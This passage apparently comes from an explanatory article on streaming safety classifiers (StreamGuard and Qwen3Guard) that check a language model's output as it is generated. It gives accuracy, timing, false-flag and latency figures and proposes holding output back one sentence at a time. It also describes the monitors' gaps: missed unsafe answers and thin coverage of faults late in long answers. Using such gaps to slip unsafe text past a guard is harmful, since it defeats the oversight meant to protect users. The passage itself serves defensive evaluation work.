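| Qwen3Guard, full-text version | Complete | 83.6 |
| StreamGuard | Unfinished | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | Unfinished | 80.4 |

Judging unfinished text thus lowered performance by about two to three points. A team can recover some of that loss by checking the full text when the answer ends, but it then has to retract any faulty text it has already released.

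Kavumba and colleagues also measured timing on 813 unsafe answers. StreamGuard flagged 92.6 percent before the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5 percent later and missed 4.9 percent. The corresponding figures for Qwen3Guard's streaming version were 89.9, 2.2 and 7.9 percent. The first sentence was the unsafe one in 91 percent of the test answers, so the test provides little evidence about faults that appear deep in a long answer. On a separate set of harmless answers chosen to resemble unsafe ones, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5 percent and Qwen3Guard 4.6 percent. When the researchers trained StreamGuard on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, it missed fewer unsafe answers (3.8 percent) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (6.8 percent).

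Each verdict took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the guard model. That is 24 to 97 percent of the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes to generate one token, and 2 to 10 percent of the time a 70-billion-parameter one takes. Checking every token is therefore a small addition to the larger model's work, but the slowest guard could barely keep up with the smaller model.

Verdicts this fast make much shorter portions practical. The gate could hold one sentence at a time and release it once the classifier had judged its last token. In the example, a 30-token sentence would appear after about 0.6 seconds. If StreamGuard's test results carried over, this would stop about 93 percent of unsafe answers before the user saw the first unsafe sentence. Without the buffer, the user would already have read the beginning of that sentence by the time the same classifier flagged it.
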